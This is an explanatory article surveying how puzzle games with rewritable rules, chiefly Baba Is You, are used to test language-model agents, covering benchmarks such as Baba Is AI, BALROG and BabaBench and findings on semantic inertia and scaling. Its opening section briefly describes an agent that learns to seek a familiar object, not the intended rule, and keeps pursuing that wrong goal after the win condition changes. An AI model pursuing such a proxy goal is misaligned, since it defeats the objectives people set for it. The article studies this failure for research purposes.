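# Games whose rules and win conditions change during play, as tests of language-model agents

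## How a game can rewrite its own win condition

In most games, the win condition, meaning the state of the game that counts as success, is fixed before the first move. In chess, for example, it is always checkmate, so a player who has learned this can rely on it in every later game. In a smaller group of games, both the rules and the win condition can change between moves. A language model, which is a program trained to continue text, becomes an agent when other software repeatedly shows it a situation, lets it choose an action, carries out the action and shows it the result. Researchers use games with changing rules to test whether such an agent pursues the current win condition or keeps doing what used to work.

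An agent that has won many times by reaching a flag may have learned to seek flags rather than to satisfy the rule that made reaching them a win, and nobody can tell which until the rule changes. This matters in practice to alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend for them. If the objectives of real systems attach to familiar objects in the same way, a system could competently pursue the wrong goal once those objects change their role.

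### Baba Is You

The best-known game of this kind is Baba Is You, a puzzle game that the Finnish developer Arvi Teikari released in March 2019. Each level is a square grid that fits on one screen and contains objects (walls, rocks, flags, skulls) and blocks that each carry one word. The player usually moves a small white creature, Baba, one cell at a time.

Baba Is You resembles Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes crates onto marked spots. Charity and Togelius (2022) note in *Keke AI Competition* that a Sokoban player can push crates but never pull them, and nothing the player does can change that rule. In Baba Is You, the player can change the rules by pushing the words that state them.

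In *Baba Is You*, a rule becomes active when blocks in neighbouring cells line up as a noun, the word IS and a property, such as WALL IS STOP. *Baba Is Universal* (Abel and Hendrickson, 2024), a mathematical analysis of the game, explains that blocks are read from left to right and from top to bottom, so a rule can be written in a row or a column. The rule stops applying as soon as the player pushes one of its blocks out of line, and applies again once the player restores the line. Some rules sit in a corner where Baba cannot get behind the blocks to push them, so they stay active for the whole level.

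Five properties matter most here. YOU gives control: every object with this property moves when the player presses a key, and a level may have several such objects or none. WIN marks the target, and the player wins when an object that is YOU shares a cell with an object that is WIN. Nothing can enter a cell that holds a STOP object. A PUSH object slides ahead of whatever walks into it. DEFEAT marks a hazard: in the sample puzzle of *NP-Hardness of a 2D, a 2.5D, and a 3D Puzzle Game* (2022), the rule SKULL IS DEFEAT means that the player's piece disappears when it touches a skull. (The version of the game that Charity and Togelius built for research has a similar property under the name KILL.)

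No object has any of these properties by nature, and a rule can give any property to any noun. Abel and Hendrickson see no fundamental difference between kinds of object. Without the rule WALL IS STOP, a wall is scenery and Baba can walk through it. A flag likewise does nothing until a rule gives it a property.

The player can even change which objects they control. *Baba is Agent* (2026), a developer's account of testing language models on the opening levels, describes a level where skulls block the way to the flag and the player cannot break SKULL IS DEFEAT. Because some pieces of wall are already beyond the skulls, the player can form WALL IS YOU, take control of the walls and move one of them onto the flag. But a player who breaks BABA IS YOU before giving YOU to something else usually has nothing left to move and must undo the push or start again.

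### A worked level: "Where do I go?"

The game's second level is the simplest example of this mechanism. At the start, a wall encloses Baba, who cannot get out because WALL IS STOP is active. No rule assigns WIN to anything, so the level cannot yet be won. As Migdał and Grabowski describe in *Baba Is Solved by Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Baba can push one block of WALL IS STOP out of line and then pass through the wall. The player can then win by assembling FLAG IS WIN and walking to the flag, or by assembling WALL IS WIN and stepping onto a piece of the wall.

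| Moment | Active rules that matter | Baba moves onto a wall tile | What would win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | BABA IS YOU, WALL IS STOP | The wall blocks the move | Nothing |
| WALL IS STOP broken | BABA IS YOU | Baba passes through | Still nothing |
| FLAG IS WIN made | BABA IS YOU, FLAG IS WIN | Baba passes through | Baba on a flag |
| WALL IS WIN made instead | BABA IS YOU, WALL IS WIN | Baba wins | Baba on any wall tile |

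The wall tile looks the same in every row of the table, but it starts as an obstacle, then becomes part of the background, and on one of the two routes ends up as the goal.

The levels that follow show how hard it can be to tell whether a player understands the game or is repeating a habit. According to *Baba is Agent*, the next level keeps the layout of "Where do I go?" but permutes the objects, so that flags take the place of the wall. Its only solution is to make FLAG IS WIN, which corresponds to the WALL IS WIN route of the level before. A player who had merely memorised FLAG IS WIN would build the right rule without any understanding. The memorised phrase fails only in the level after that, where the flag is a decoy and the player must form ROCK IS WIN.

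### States, rules and winning states

Some notation makes the difference from an ordinary game exact. Let *s* be a state, meaning the position of every object and word block on the board. Let *R*(*s*) be the set of active rules, found by scanning the board's rows and columns. If the player takes action *a*, the transition function *T*(*s*, *a*; *R*) gives the next state. It depends on *R* because the same key press has different results under different rules. Let *W*(*R*) be the set of winning states under the rules *R*. In Baba Is You, these are the states in which some cell holds both an object that *R* makes YOU and an object that *R* makes WIN. If *R* makes nothing WIN, *W*(*R*) is empty.

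One turn then runs as follows:

1. Read the active rules *R*(*s*) off the current board.
2. Apply the action to get the new board, *s′* = *T*(*s*, *a*; *R*(*s*)).
3. Read the rules again, since the move may have shifted a word block, to get *R*(*s′*).
4. The player has won if *s′* belongs to *W*(*R*(*s′*)).

In Sokoban, the third step has no effect. *R* and *W* never change, so one could drop *R* from the notation. In Baba Is You, a single push can change *s*, which can change the rules and, through them, both *T* and *W*.

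The notation follows *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which also makes the transition function depend on the current rules. Its planning program recomputes which objects are YOU and which are WIN for each state it evaluates. While a WIN rule is active, the program ranks states higher when a YOU object is closer to a WIN object, measured in rows plus columns. When no WIN rule is active, that distance is undefined and the game can't be won without changing the rules, so the program moves toward the nearest word block instead.

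Baba Is You can also be described as a single larger game whose rules never change, because the procedure *R* for reading rules off the board is fixed. This larger game has a constant transition function, *T\**(*s*, *a*) = *T*(*s*, *a*; *R*(*s*)), and a constant set of winning states, *W\** = {*s* : *s* ∈ *W*(*R*(*s*))}, which is why ordinary search programs can play it. In the research version by Charity and Togelius, the game is deterministic and each stored state includes its list of active rules, so a program can look ahead through rule changes just as it does through moves.

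But *W\** has no short description in terms of objects. In the level "Where do I go?", it includes boards with Baba on the flag and boards with Baba on a wall, each only when certain words are lined up elsewhere. An agent whose goal is "reach the flag" is aiming for only one of these cases, and its goal omits the arrangement of words needed to win that way.

The objection also depends on the rules being visible on the board. If an experimenter changes them from outside, *R* is no longer a function of what the agent can see and must be written with a time index, as *R*ₜ.

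### Three questions about a change of rules

In Baba Is You, the player changes the rules, usually on purpose, so the agent must foresee the change. It has to consider what would count as winning under rules that do not yet hold, and decide which of those rules to bring about. When an experimenter changes the rules in the middle of an episode (one continuous run of the agent, from start to success, failure or time limit), the agent must react to the change instead of planning it. An agent could well have one of these abilities without the other.

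A rule change can be announced or silent. An agent is told about an announced change or can read it in what it observes, but it can discover a silent change only from the results of its own actions. Changes in Baba Is You count as announced because the words that state the rules are visible on the board. Card-sorting tests use silent changes. The experimenter switches the sorting rule without saying so, and the agent learns of the switch only when answers that used to be right are marked wrong. Persisting with the old rule after such feedback is called perseveration.

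How clearly a game shows a rule change depends a good deal on the harness, the software that shows the model the game, offers it tools and carries out its moves. The harness in *Baba is Eval* (2025), a developer's early attempt to connect a model to the original game, prints each level as a grid of text. WALL, IS and STOP appear in neighbouring cells, and the model has to work out that they form a rule. Xu and colleagues list the active rules above the map in their prompts. *Baba is Agent* gives the model a tool that reports the active rules, the positions of the YOU and WIN objects and, where one exists, the shortest path to a win. All three harnesses show the change, but the tool in *Baba is Agent* also handles much of what the test might have been meant to measure. A score on such a game therefore reflects both the model and the harness.

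A rule change can alter how objects behave (*T*), the win condition (*W*), or both. Breaking WALL IS STOP lets Baba walk through walls, which alters *T* and leaves *W* unchanged. Making FLAG IS WIN alters only *W*, because every object moves as before but some states now count as won. Replacing BABA IS YOU with ROCK IS YOU alters both, since the player now controls a rock and must get a rock to the target. An agent can cope with a change in *T* by finding a new route to the same goal, so only a change in *W* tests whether it updates the goal itself.

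### From noticing a change to acting on it

When the win condition changes, an agent must complete four steps, and it can fail at any of them. Suppose that FLAG IS WIN has been active for some time and WALL IS WIN replaces it. The agent must first notice the change. It must then work out the new objective, in this case by reading that walls are now the target. After a silent change, this step can take many trials, because learning that the old answer is wrong does not reveal the right one. Next, the agent must plan a way to reach the objective, which may require pushing more words. Finally, it must carry out the plan. Redirection here means acting toward the new win condition after a change, not just noticing the change.

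*Baba is Eval* similarly treats tracking the rules, tracking the win condition, planning and entering the right inputs as separate subtasks. A model can succeed at one step and fail at another. Xu and colleagues describe models that acknowledge a rule but then propose moves based on the usual meaning of its words instead, a failure they call semantic inertia.

Losing a level is therefore weak evidence that an agent kept pursuing an old goal. It may have understood the new goal but failed to plan a way to reach it, and planning can be hard even when the rules stay the same. Abel and Hendrickson proved that no algorithm can decide whether every level can be won in an idealised Baba Is You, where any number of copies of an object can fit in one cell. In the levels they built for the proof, the words never move and the rules never change.

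A won level can also mislead, as the memorised FLAG IS WIN does in the level where flags stand in for walls. An agent's first moves after the win condition changes are better evidence of whether it has adapted than the final result, provided the old and new goals lie in different directions. If an agent correctly states that walls now win but then heads for the flag, it has noticed the change but is still pursuing the old goal.

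## Baba Is AI and the first tests of language models, 2024 to 2025

Researchers began to test language models on Baba Is You in 2024, and the models did badly. Models from 2026 do far better, as Migdał and Grabowski found on the original game. The early studies are still useful because several had separate levels for reading a rule and for changing one.

### Plans written from a single picture

In July 2024, a group at MIT and the University of Virginia published the first benchmark, or standard set of test problems. *Baba Is AI* (Cloos, Jens and colleagues, 2024) is a simplified version of the game built on Minigrid, a software library for small grid worlds. It has five kinds of object (Baba, walls, keys, doors and balls) and three properties (YOU, WIN and STOP). A rule counts only when its blocks form a row, whereas the original game also accepts columns.

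Each model received a picture of the starting position and had to write a plan instead of playing the level. The plan could use three kinds of step: go to an object, make a rule, or break a rule. In one level, a wall separates Baba from a door, WALL IS STOP is active, and no WIN rule is complete. The winning plan is `break[wall is stop], make[door is win], goto[door]`.

Cloos and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model first saw ten example pictures with their winning plans. It explained how each plan followed from its picture, wrote a general procedure, and applied that procedure to a new picture. The researchers told the models that every level had exactly one winning plan, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched that plan exactly. They collected five answers for each test environment and repeated the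 whole experiment five times with different examples and tests.

The easiest tests needed only a goto step. A WIN rule was already active, and the model had to name the object to reach while ignoring distractors. GPT-4o made no mistakes when the board had no distractors, an extra object, an extra noun block, or both. All three models did worse when the extra noun block was part of another active rule. In the published example, BALL IS WIN and DOOR IS WIN are both active, but the board contains no door, so the model has to check the rules against the objects on the board to see that it should go to the ball.

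Average accuracy also fell when the researchers ran a wall down the middle of every board, even though WALL IS STOP was inactive.

In the next test, the models had to combine familiar steps in a new way. The ten examples covered three kinds of plan: goto alone, make then goto, and break then goto. The test levels required break, then make, then goto. All three models scored low, whichever of the four kinds of plan the researchers held back for the test. A model that matched each new board to the most similar example would fail this test even if it could read every active rule.

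The hardest set used boards that looked similar and contained the same objects but had different solutions. On one board, the player must break WALL IS STOP, use the freed WALL block to make WALL IS WIN, and step onto the wall. On another, WALL IS STOP sits in a corner where the player cannot break it, and Baba is shut in a room. The player has to replace BABA IS YOU with KEY IS YOU, take control of a key on the far side of the wall, use it to push DOOR IS WIN together, and move it to the door. Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 20.0% of the time, GPT-4o 17.3% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 14.7%. The standard deviations were larger than the averages, at about 21 to 29 percentage points, so the order of the three models means little.

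Models also made errors unrelated to the rules, such as naming objects that were not on the board or describing clear paths as blocked.

The model writes its plan from one picture of the board, taken before play begins, so the test cannot show whether an agent notices a change during play. The model never sees the board that its own make or break step would produce, so it cannot learn from the result. A model that writes make[door is win] has included a new win condition in its plan, but the test does not show whether it would then head for the door. The model also has no old goal to give up, except perhaps the kinds of plan it picked up from the ten examples.

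### Playing one move at a time

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, November 2024) made Baba Is AI interactive. It tests models as agents on six games, and its Baba Is AI part has 40 levels. The model gets no worked examples. On each turn it moves up, down, left or right, or waits, and then receives a description of the new board. Its history holds up to 16 observations. An episode scores 100 if the model wins and 0 otherwise.

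A small program called a text wrapper writes the description of the board. It lists the active rules first, then the position of each object and word block relative to the player. In the sample observation that Paglieri and colleagues print, the only active rule is BABA IS YOU. The WIN block is directly above Baba, and the IS block is to the left of the WIN block. The KEY block is immediately to Baba's left, and a key object is one step to the right of Baba and two steps down.

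To win this level with the key, the model must get KEY into the cell to the left of IS and WIN, which are already side by side. Baba can move left to push KEY one cell, go down and left to get underneath it, then move up to push it into line. These four moves form the rule, and five more take Baba to the key. In the earlier benchmark, the whole answer would have been make[key is win], goto[key], with the first step covering all four moves that form the rule.

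Once KEY slides into place, the new rule appears in the wrapper's list, so the model is told of the change. It is also told beforehand, in the prompt, that the goal is usually to reach an object defined as WIN, "but this can be changed", and that changing the win condition is a possible solution.

The published score measures only whether the model won, averaged over 40 levels, with no separate figure for the levels where the model must build the WIN rule itself. It therefore does not show, as a record of the game would, how a model behaves after the win condition changes.

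In the first results, Meta's Llama 3.2 90B won 43.9% of episodes and its Llama 3.1 70B won 40.0%, compared with 37.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 33.7% for GPT-4o. Llama 3.2 90B's ten-point lead over GPT-4o is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is probably real, but its lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be due to chance.

Adding a picture of the board to the text lowered most models' scores. Llama 3.2 90B fell to 21.9% and GPT-4o to 18.6%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed almost level at 31.4%. The models still had the text, so the picture must have interfered with their use of it. Some of the failures in Cloos and colleagues' picture-only tests may therefore have been failures of vision.

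Paglieri and colleagues also describe a "knowing-doing gap", though their evidence comes from NetHack, a dungeon game in the same collection. Models that correctly answered that rotten food is dangerous still ate it during play. If the same holds in Baba Is You, a model that correctly states the win condition won't necessarily act on it.

Researchers still use the text version for small models. In *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026), Ko, Lee and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to keep several ways of winning a level available. For their training data, they returned to positions in the middle of a won game and let a stronger model try other moves. This raised the success rate on Baba Is AI by 16 percentage points compared with training on separately played games.

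In October 2026, Chen, Liu and colleagues included Baba Is AI among the 138 environments of *System1-Arena*, which compares ordinary language models with models that choose from a list of options without writing out any reasoning. They limited each Baba Is AI episode to twice the length of the shortest solution. They made this kind of adjustment where random moves won at least a fifth of episodes, or where models generally won at least nine in ten. Part of the task had therefore been too easy without the limit, and some wins before it was added may have required little understanding of the rules.

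### Programs that play the game

Another approach has the model write a program to play the game instead of choosing each move itself. Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues published this test in *From Code to Play* in December 2024 and later updated it with newer models. Eleven models each wrote Python functions that receive the current board every turn and return a direction or the command to wait. The researchers ran each program, showed the model the program's reward and moves, and asked for a better version. Each model had ten trials per level, with up to ten such rounds per trial.

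The ten levels come from Charity and Togelius's research version of the game. Each can be won in fewer than 20 moves, and the models were allowed 100. Every level involves reading rules, and most involve something else as well. The table combines the results of all eleven models, for a total of 110 trials per level.

| Level | What it requires besides reading rules | Trials won, of 110 | Models with at least one win, of 11 |
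|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | 100 | 11 |
| 2 | Creating a rule | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | Creating a rule | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Nothing | 50 | 10 |
| 5 | Creating a rule | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Destroying a rule | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Moving objects | 76 | 11 |
| 8 | Destroying a rule | 88 | 11 |
| 9 | Destroying a rule | 4 | 3 |
| 10 | Destroying a rule | 9 | 3 |

Eberhardinger and colleagues conclude that the models could mostly interpret existing rules but struggled to create or destroy them. The evidence that they struggled is stronger for creating rules, where the models won 9 of 330 trials, all on one level. It is weaker for destroying rules, because every model won level 8, which requires destroying a rule, at least 40% of the time. The need to destroy a rule therefore doesn't fully explain why levels 6, 9 and 10 were harder than level 8.

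Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, winning on eight levels, but on two of these it won only one of ten trials. The researchers warn that ten trials are too few to compare models on the levels that hardly any model solved.

A program receives the board on every turn, so it could reread the rules after each push, as the planning program of Xu and colleagues does. But the model saw the starting board before writing the program. If these levels play out the same way each time, the model could have written a fixed list of moves that would score just as well, so a win does not show that the program tracks the win condition.

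### Confusing a word with the thing it names

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. The sentence "the flag is red" uses the word "flag" to talk about a flag, while "'flag' has four letters" only mentions the word. In Baba Is You, a FLAG block on its own is only an object to push. When it is part of the line FLAG IS WIN, it refers to every flag on the board, and the line makes each one a target.

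van Wetten, Plaat and van Duijn (2025), in *Baba is LLM*, apply this distinction to the game. They treat pushing the blocks as mention and the rule that the blocks form as use. A player has to connect the two by handling words as objects in order to give them force as rules. In June 2025 the three researchers, from Leiden University, reported that language models often failed to do this.

They tested six models on 14 fairly simple levels. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute AI2. As in Baba Is AI, the models wrote a solution instead of playing, but here each level was a grid of characters. A small f stood for a flag and a capital F for the word FLAG, while 1, 2 and 3 stood for IS, YOU and WIN. The rule FLAG IS WIN appeared as F13.

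The researchers used three prompts. The simplest explained the game and the characters, the second added the active rules, and the third also described the possible actions. The researchers graded the answers by hand at four stages: interpreting the level, stating the problem, proposing a solution, and listing the actions.

With the simplest prompt, most answers were wrong because the models could not work out which rules were active. Even GPT-4o had trouble with rules written vertically. When the prompt listed the active rules, GPT-4o usually described the obstacle correctly and proposed reasonable solutions, but the actions it listed often did not match those solutions. Adding a description of the possible actions further helped GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash but did not consistently help the smaller models.

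The smaller models often mistook words for objects. The larger OLMo model aimed to reach the WIN block, treating the word itself as the goal. The smaller one planned to move Baba to "the FLAG (F13)" and placed Baba at B12. On the grid, F13 and B12 are the rules FLAG IS WIN and BABA IS YOU, so the model had mistaken the text of the win condition for the flag's location.

Other errors came from assuming that an object named in a rule was on the board. In levels 4 and 5, most models took FLAG IS WIN to mean that there was a flag. There was none, and the player had to make one by turning another object into a flag with a rule like ROCK IS FLAG. GPT-4o instead suggested pushing a rock aside to reach the flag. In level 5, where the words FLAG IS ROCK also appear, some models decided that the flag was inside the rock. Cloos and colleagues had similarly put DOOR IS WIN on a board without a door,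 but there the player could ignore that rule and still win.

Models also had trouble breaking rules. Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B tended to propose a new rule when they needed to remove an old one, and sometimes proposed rules that were already active or impossible to form with the available blocks. GPT-4o proposed breaking rules that the player could not break. Gemini 1.5 Flash rarely proposed breaking a rule until the prompt listed it as an action, which suggests that part of the problem was that earlier prompts had not mentioned the option.

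Gemini 1.5 Flash also produced the most inventive solution in the study. In level 12, where lava destroys Baba, it proposed breaking BABA IS MELT, making LAVA IS MELT so that the lava disappears, and then making BABA IS WIN. Since Baba is already YOU, that last rule wins the level immediately. More direct solutions existed, but this one deliberately changes the win condition.

van Wetten and colleagues then fine-tuned Mistral 7B and the smaller OLMo model, meaning that they trained them further on examples chosen for the task. Mistral 7B became better at telling blocks from objects, and OLMo at stating what stood in the way. Neither became clearly better at solving levels, and OLMo still sometimes treated word blocks as the thing the player controls. The training set was lopsided, however. It held 10,500 general logic questions, 289 questions about the game and only 15 solved levels, so it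 says little about what a larger set of solved levels could teach.

### Reading a win condition and changing one

In these studies, models read a win condition more easily than they changed one, both in plans written from pictures and in programs that play the game. This may be because levels with a rule to change need longer plans and more pushing, which would make them harder even for a player who understood the rules perfectly. The program results suggest that pushing was not the main obstacle, since all eleven models solved the level that required moving objects, winning 76 of 110 trials, but planning several steps ahead may have been.

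Models were not fully reliable at reading either, since they lost track of the win condition when its noun referred to no object on the board. The studies also don't establish whether a model gives up a win condition it has already been pursuing. In their levels, the player must complete a missing rule or clear an obstacle, and no score separately measures the moves a model makes after one working WIN rule replaces another.

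## BabaBench: rules that contradict what words usually mean

In the text that language models learn from, walls often block people and lava often burns them. Many of the rules in the earlier studies matched that text, so a model that took WALL IS STOP for a permanent fact about walls would often have made the same moves as a model that had read the board. In January 2026, Xu and colleagues, most of them at Peking University, published BabaBench, a set of levels designed to tell these two models apart. Their paper, *Code over Words*, also reports that larger models follow counterintuitive rules less well than smaller ones, and describes a way to train a small model to follow them. A revised version with more experiments came out in July 2026.

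### Semantic inertia and the three tiers

Semantic inertia is the pull of a word's usual meaning when a rule in force contradicts it. Xu and colleagues compare it to the Stroop effect in psychology, in which people who see the word RED printed in green ink are slow to name the ink colour because the word's meaning interferes. In Baba Is You, the word "wall" suggests an obstacle, but the rule WALL IS YOU turns walls into the pieces the player moves.

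Unlike perseveration, which comes from earlier success in the game, semantic inertia comes from training, so it can cause a mistake on an agent's first move in a new level.

The researchers built 45 scenarios by hand and produced more by moving objects and recombining rules. The levels come in three tiers:

- **Tier 1, semantic alignment.** The rules fit common sense, as with WALL IS STOP or KEY IS OPEN.
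- **Tier 2, semantic conflict.** The rules contradict common sense, as with LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU.
- **Tier 3, dynamic plasticity.** The rules must change during the episode. For example, the player forms WALL IS PASS to escape from an enclosure, then breaks the rule again so that a pursuer cannot follow.

For the main tests, Xu and colleagues sampled 45 paired levels for tiers 1 and 2, and 50 levels for tier 3. The pairing is useful for working out why a model fails. A model that does badly in both tiers 1 and 2 probably has trouble with planning, whereas one that does badly only in tier 2 may have trouble with the meaning of the words.

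### How strongly habit pulls on the next move

The first experiment looked at single moves. The prompt described a board and its active rules and asked which of UP, DOWN, LEFT and RIGHT was correct. For each scenario, the researchers had marked one move that the rules call for and one that common sense suggests, such as a detour around lava that the rules make harmless. They then read off the probability that the model assigned to each of these words as the next word of its answer. The score is

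ΔP = P(move the rules imply | *S*) − P(move habit implies | *S*),

where *S* is the situation in the prompt. A negative score indicates semantic inertia.

Suppose WALL IS YOU is active and a piece of wall needs to move right to reach the flag. A model that still treats Baba as the player would move up instead. If the model gives RIGHT a probability of 0.25 and UP a probability of 0.43, then ΔP = 0.25 − 0.43 = −0.18. If a differently worded prompt changes these probabilities to 0.52 and 0.23, ΔP rises to +0.29.

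Xu and colleagues tested Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Its average score was −0.18 when the prompt stated the rules in ordinary language and +0.29 when the prompt gave them as code. The researchers conclude that ordinary language activates a word's usual associations and that code suppresses them.

The prompts differ less than this suggests, because both use the word "wall". The ordinary version contains a sentence like "The rule is: 'Wall is You'". The code version contains an assignment that links 'Wall' to 'You' and asks which action is valid under the transition function. The code version may therefore work because it presents the rule as something to apply exactly, rather than because it removes the word's associations.

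ΔP also doesn't show how likely a model is to make the habitual move. A model that gives 0.60 to the right move and 0.40 to the habitual one gets the same score as a model that gives them 0.25 and 0.05, although the first is much more likely to make the habitual move. A model that guesses at random, giving all four moves the same probability, scores 0.

### Success rates by tier

In the second experiment, models had to win whole levels. When a model acted directly, its prompt contained a key to the symbols, the active rules and a text map, and it had to return the complete sequence of moves. In Xu and colleagues' example level, Baba stands in a walled room with a rock to its right. The flag is just beyond the rock, in a gap in the wall, and ROCK IS PUSH is active. The answer is RIGHT, RIGHT. The first move pushes the rock onto the flag's cell, and the second pushes it out of the room and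 puts Baba on the flag.

| Player, acting directly | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6% | 82.2% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.2% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| o1-preview | 57.8% | 11.1% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 17.8% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | 15.6% | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |

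(One entry cannot be quite right. A score of 2.2% is one level out of 45, but tier 3 has 50 levels, so Qwen2.5-72B should have a multiple of 2%.)

Gemini 3 Pro won 28 of 45 levels in tier 1 and only 6 of 45 in tier 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5's wins fell from 26 to 6. Xu and colleagues call this a failure of inhibition, or an inability to suppress the words' usual meanings.

Some of their evidence supports that reading. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers, occasionally identified the rule WALL IS YOU in its reasoning but then treated the wall as an obstacle in its final answer.

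But tier 2 may also be harder to plan for. People did 13 percentage points worse there than in tier 1, even though they had just watched someone explain the rules and presumably understood them. Under WALL IS YOU, every piece of wall moves at each key press, so the player has to keep track of many pieces at once, which would be awkward even if the pieces had meaningless names. A sample of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning also supports this explanation, because the model understood what ROCK IS YOU meant. It correctly worked out that it now controlled the rocks, that Baba had become inert, and that it had to move a rock onto the flag.

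The models also reasoned for longer in tier 2. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average rose from about 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 3,300. DeepSeek-v3.2's average reached 16,000, the maximum the researchers allowed. Many of its attempts must therefore have ended before it finished reasoning, and those failures are weak evidence about semantic inertia.

A test that requires almost no planning helps separate the two explanations. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a written commentary on a penalty shootout and asked who had won. Each side took five shots, so the task required only counting. In one version a team scored by missing the net, in another the team with the lowest score won, and in a third the teams shot a net into a ball. The lowest-score version simply changes the win condition. The two models trained to reason before answering were right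 every time, and the others about 90% of the time.

Reasoning models can therefore follow an inverted rule without error when little else is difficult. They may still show semantic inertia in Baba Is You, where they have to apply the odd rule at every step of a long plan. The fall from 62% to 13% seems to reflect both strange rules and hard planning, but BabaBench does not measure how much each contributes.

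No one seems to have published a rerun of BabaBench on newer models. Its low scores probably don't reflect what those models can do, since Migdał and Grabowski report that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have solved the original game, where some levels also require rules like WALL IS YOU.

### Do larger models do worse?

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse at a task than smaller ones. Xu and colleagues say that semantic inertia follows this pattern because larger models have learned stronger associations. Their evidence is the average ΔP of ten models from three families.

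| Model | ΔP, ordinary language | ΔP, code |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | +0.155 | +0.018 |
| Pythia 1.4B | +0.030 | +0.091 |
| Pythia 12B | −0.112 | +0.180 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | +0.484 | +0.098 |
| Qwen3 8B | +0.172 | +0.160 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.089 | +0.252 |
| Llama-3 1B | −0.098 | +0.091 |
| Llama-3 3B | −0.096 | +0.145 |
| Llama-3 8B | −0.157 | +0.223 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.183 | +0.290 |

With ordinary language, the score falls as model size increases in all three families, apart from a tiny rise between the two smallest Llama models. With code, the score rises with size. The evidence is weakest for the comparison the paper stresses, between Llama-3 8B and Llama-3 70B. Their 95% confidence intervals are −0.27 to −0.05 for 8B and −0.30 to −0.07 for 70B, so the difference could easily be chance. In the Pythia and Qwen3 families, the intervals of the smallest and largest models do not overlap.

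However, Qwen3 0.6B with ordinary language has the best score in the table, well ahead of Llama-3 70B with code. It seems unlikely that Qwen3 0.6B understands WALL IS YOU better than all the others, or that Pythia 160M, which is even smaller, follows the rules at all. A bias toward certain words could produce such scores. Xu and colleagues shuffled the order of the moves in the prompt, which guards against a bias toward the first option but not toward the word UP. If the small models' positive scores come from something other than following rules, the decline in scores with size is not evidence that larger models follow rules less well.

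The success rates contradict the claim more directly. Qwen2.5-72B beat Qwen2.5-7B in every tier. In tier 2 it won 6.7% of levels against the smaller model's 2.2% when acting directly, 20.0% against 6.7% when prompted to think step by step, and 53.3% against 11.1% when writing code. Xu and colleagues point out that some very large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, did no better in tier 2 than much smaller ones. But GPT-OSS-120B also won only 8.9% of tier 1 levels, so some of its difficulties had nothing to do with counterintuitive rules.

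The table of success rates shows that strong models lost their advantage in tier 2. Gemini 3 Pro won more than three times as many levels as DeepSeek-v3.2 in tier 1, but the same number in tier 2. This is a weaker finding than inverse scaling, which would require the stronger model to do worse.

A better-controlled experiment found the opposite trend. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, gave models short prompts that redefine a word. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor", so the right answer is "forest" and the tempting one is "hospital". A control prompt replaces "doctor" with a word like "class", which has no strong link to either answer. Interference is the amount by which the familiar word reduces the model's preference for the right answer:

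Interference = [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] with "class" − [log P(forest) − log P(hospital)] with "doctor".

For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google, the first bracket averaged 16.64 over several neutral words and the second was 8.03, giving an interference of 8.61. The familiar word greatly reduced the margin, but at 8.03 the model still gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so it would have answered correctly. ΔP has no neutral-word control, so it cannot show how a model would have scored if the word had carried no associations.

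Wang found interference on average in all 11 models tested, which supports the basic idea of semantic inertia. It was strongest when the prompt presented the definition as the rule of a game. After adjustment for model family, word frequency and other factors, interference was smaller in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. This shows that interference does not always get stronger with size, but the largest model tested had nine billion parameters, so the experiment does not show what happens at 70 billion.

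Another experiment by Wang addresses the idea that models fail because they cannot suppress a word's old meaning. In five small models, Wang copied internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads, from the control prompt into the conflict prompt. Copying them at three words (the word being defined, its new meaning, and the word in the later question) restored nearly all of the lost preference for the right answer. When the activation for the new meaning came from an unrelated item, the tempting answer still became less likely, but the right answer lost much more support. Weakening the old association was therefore not enough, because the model also had to keep the new meaning attached to the word. All the items redefined words as their opposites, such as "small" as "big", so the result may not apply to other kinds of redefinition.

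### Writing the game as a program

Asking a model for code instead of moves raised most of the scores on BabaBench. In tier 2, the scores of Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both rose from 13.3% to 31.1%. In tier 3, Gemini's rose to 28% and Claude's to 30%. Qwen2.5-72B scored higher than both in those tiers, with 53.3% in tier 2 and 42.0% in tier 3, but lower in tier 1, where it won 62.2% of levels, compared with 71.1% for Gemini and 68.9% for Claude.

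It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from better use of the rules. Xu and colleagues say the model writes a script to solve the level, but in the coding prompt they print, they ask for a simulator with one function that computes the next board and another that checks for a win. If a search program then used the simulator to find the moves, the model no longer had to plan. The prompt's key is also confusing because it reverses the map's notation, in which capital letters stand for word blocks and small letters for objects. Van Wetten and colleagues found that models easily mix up words and objects even without a mislabelled key.

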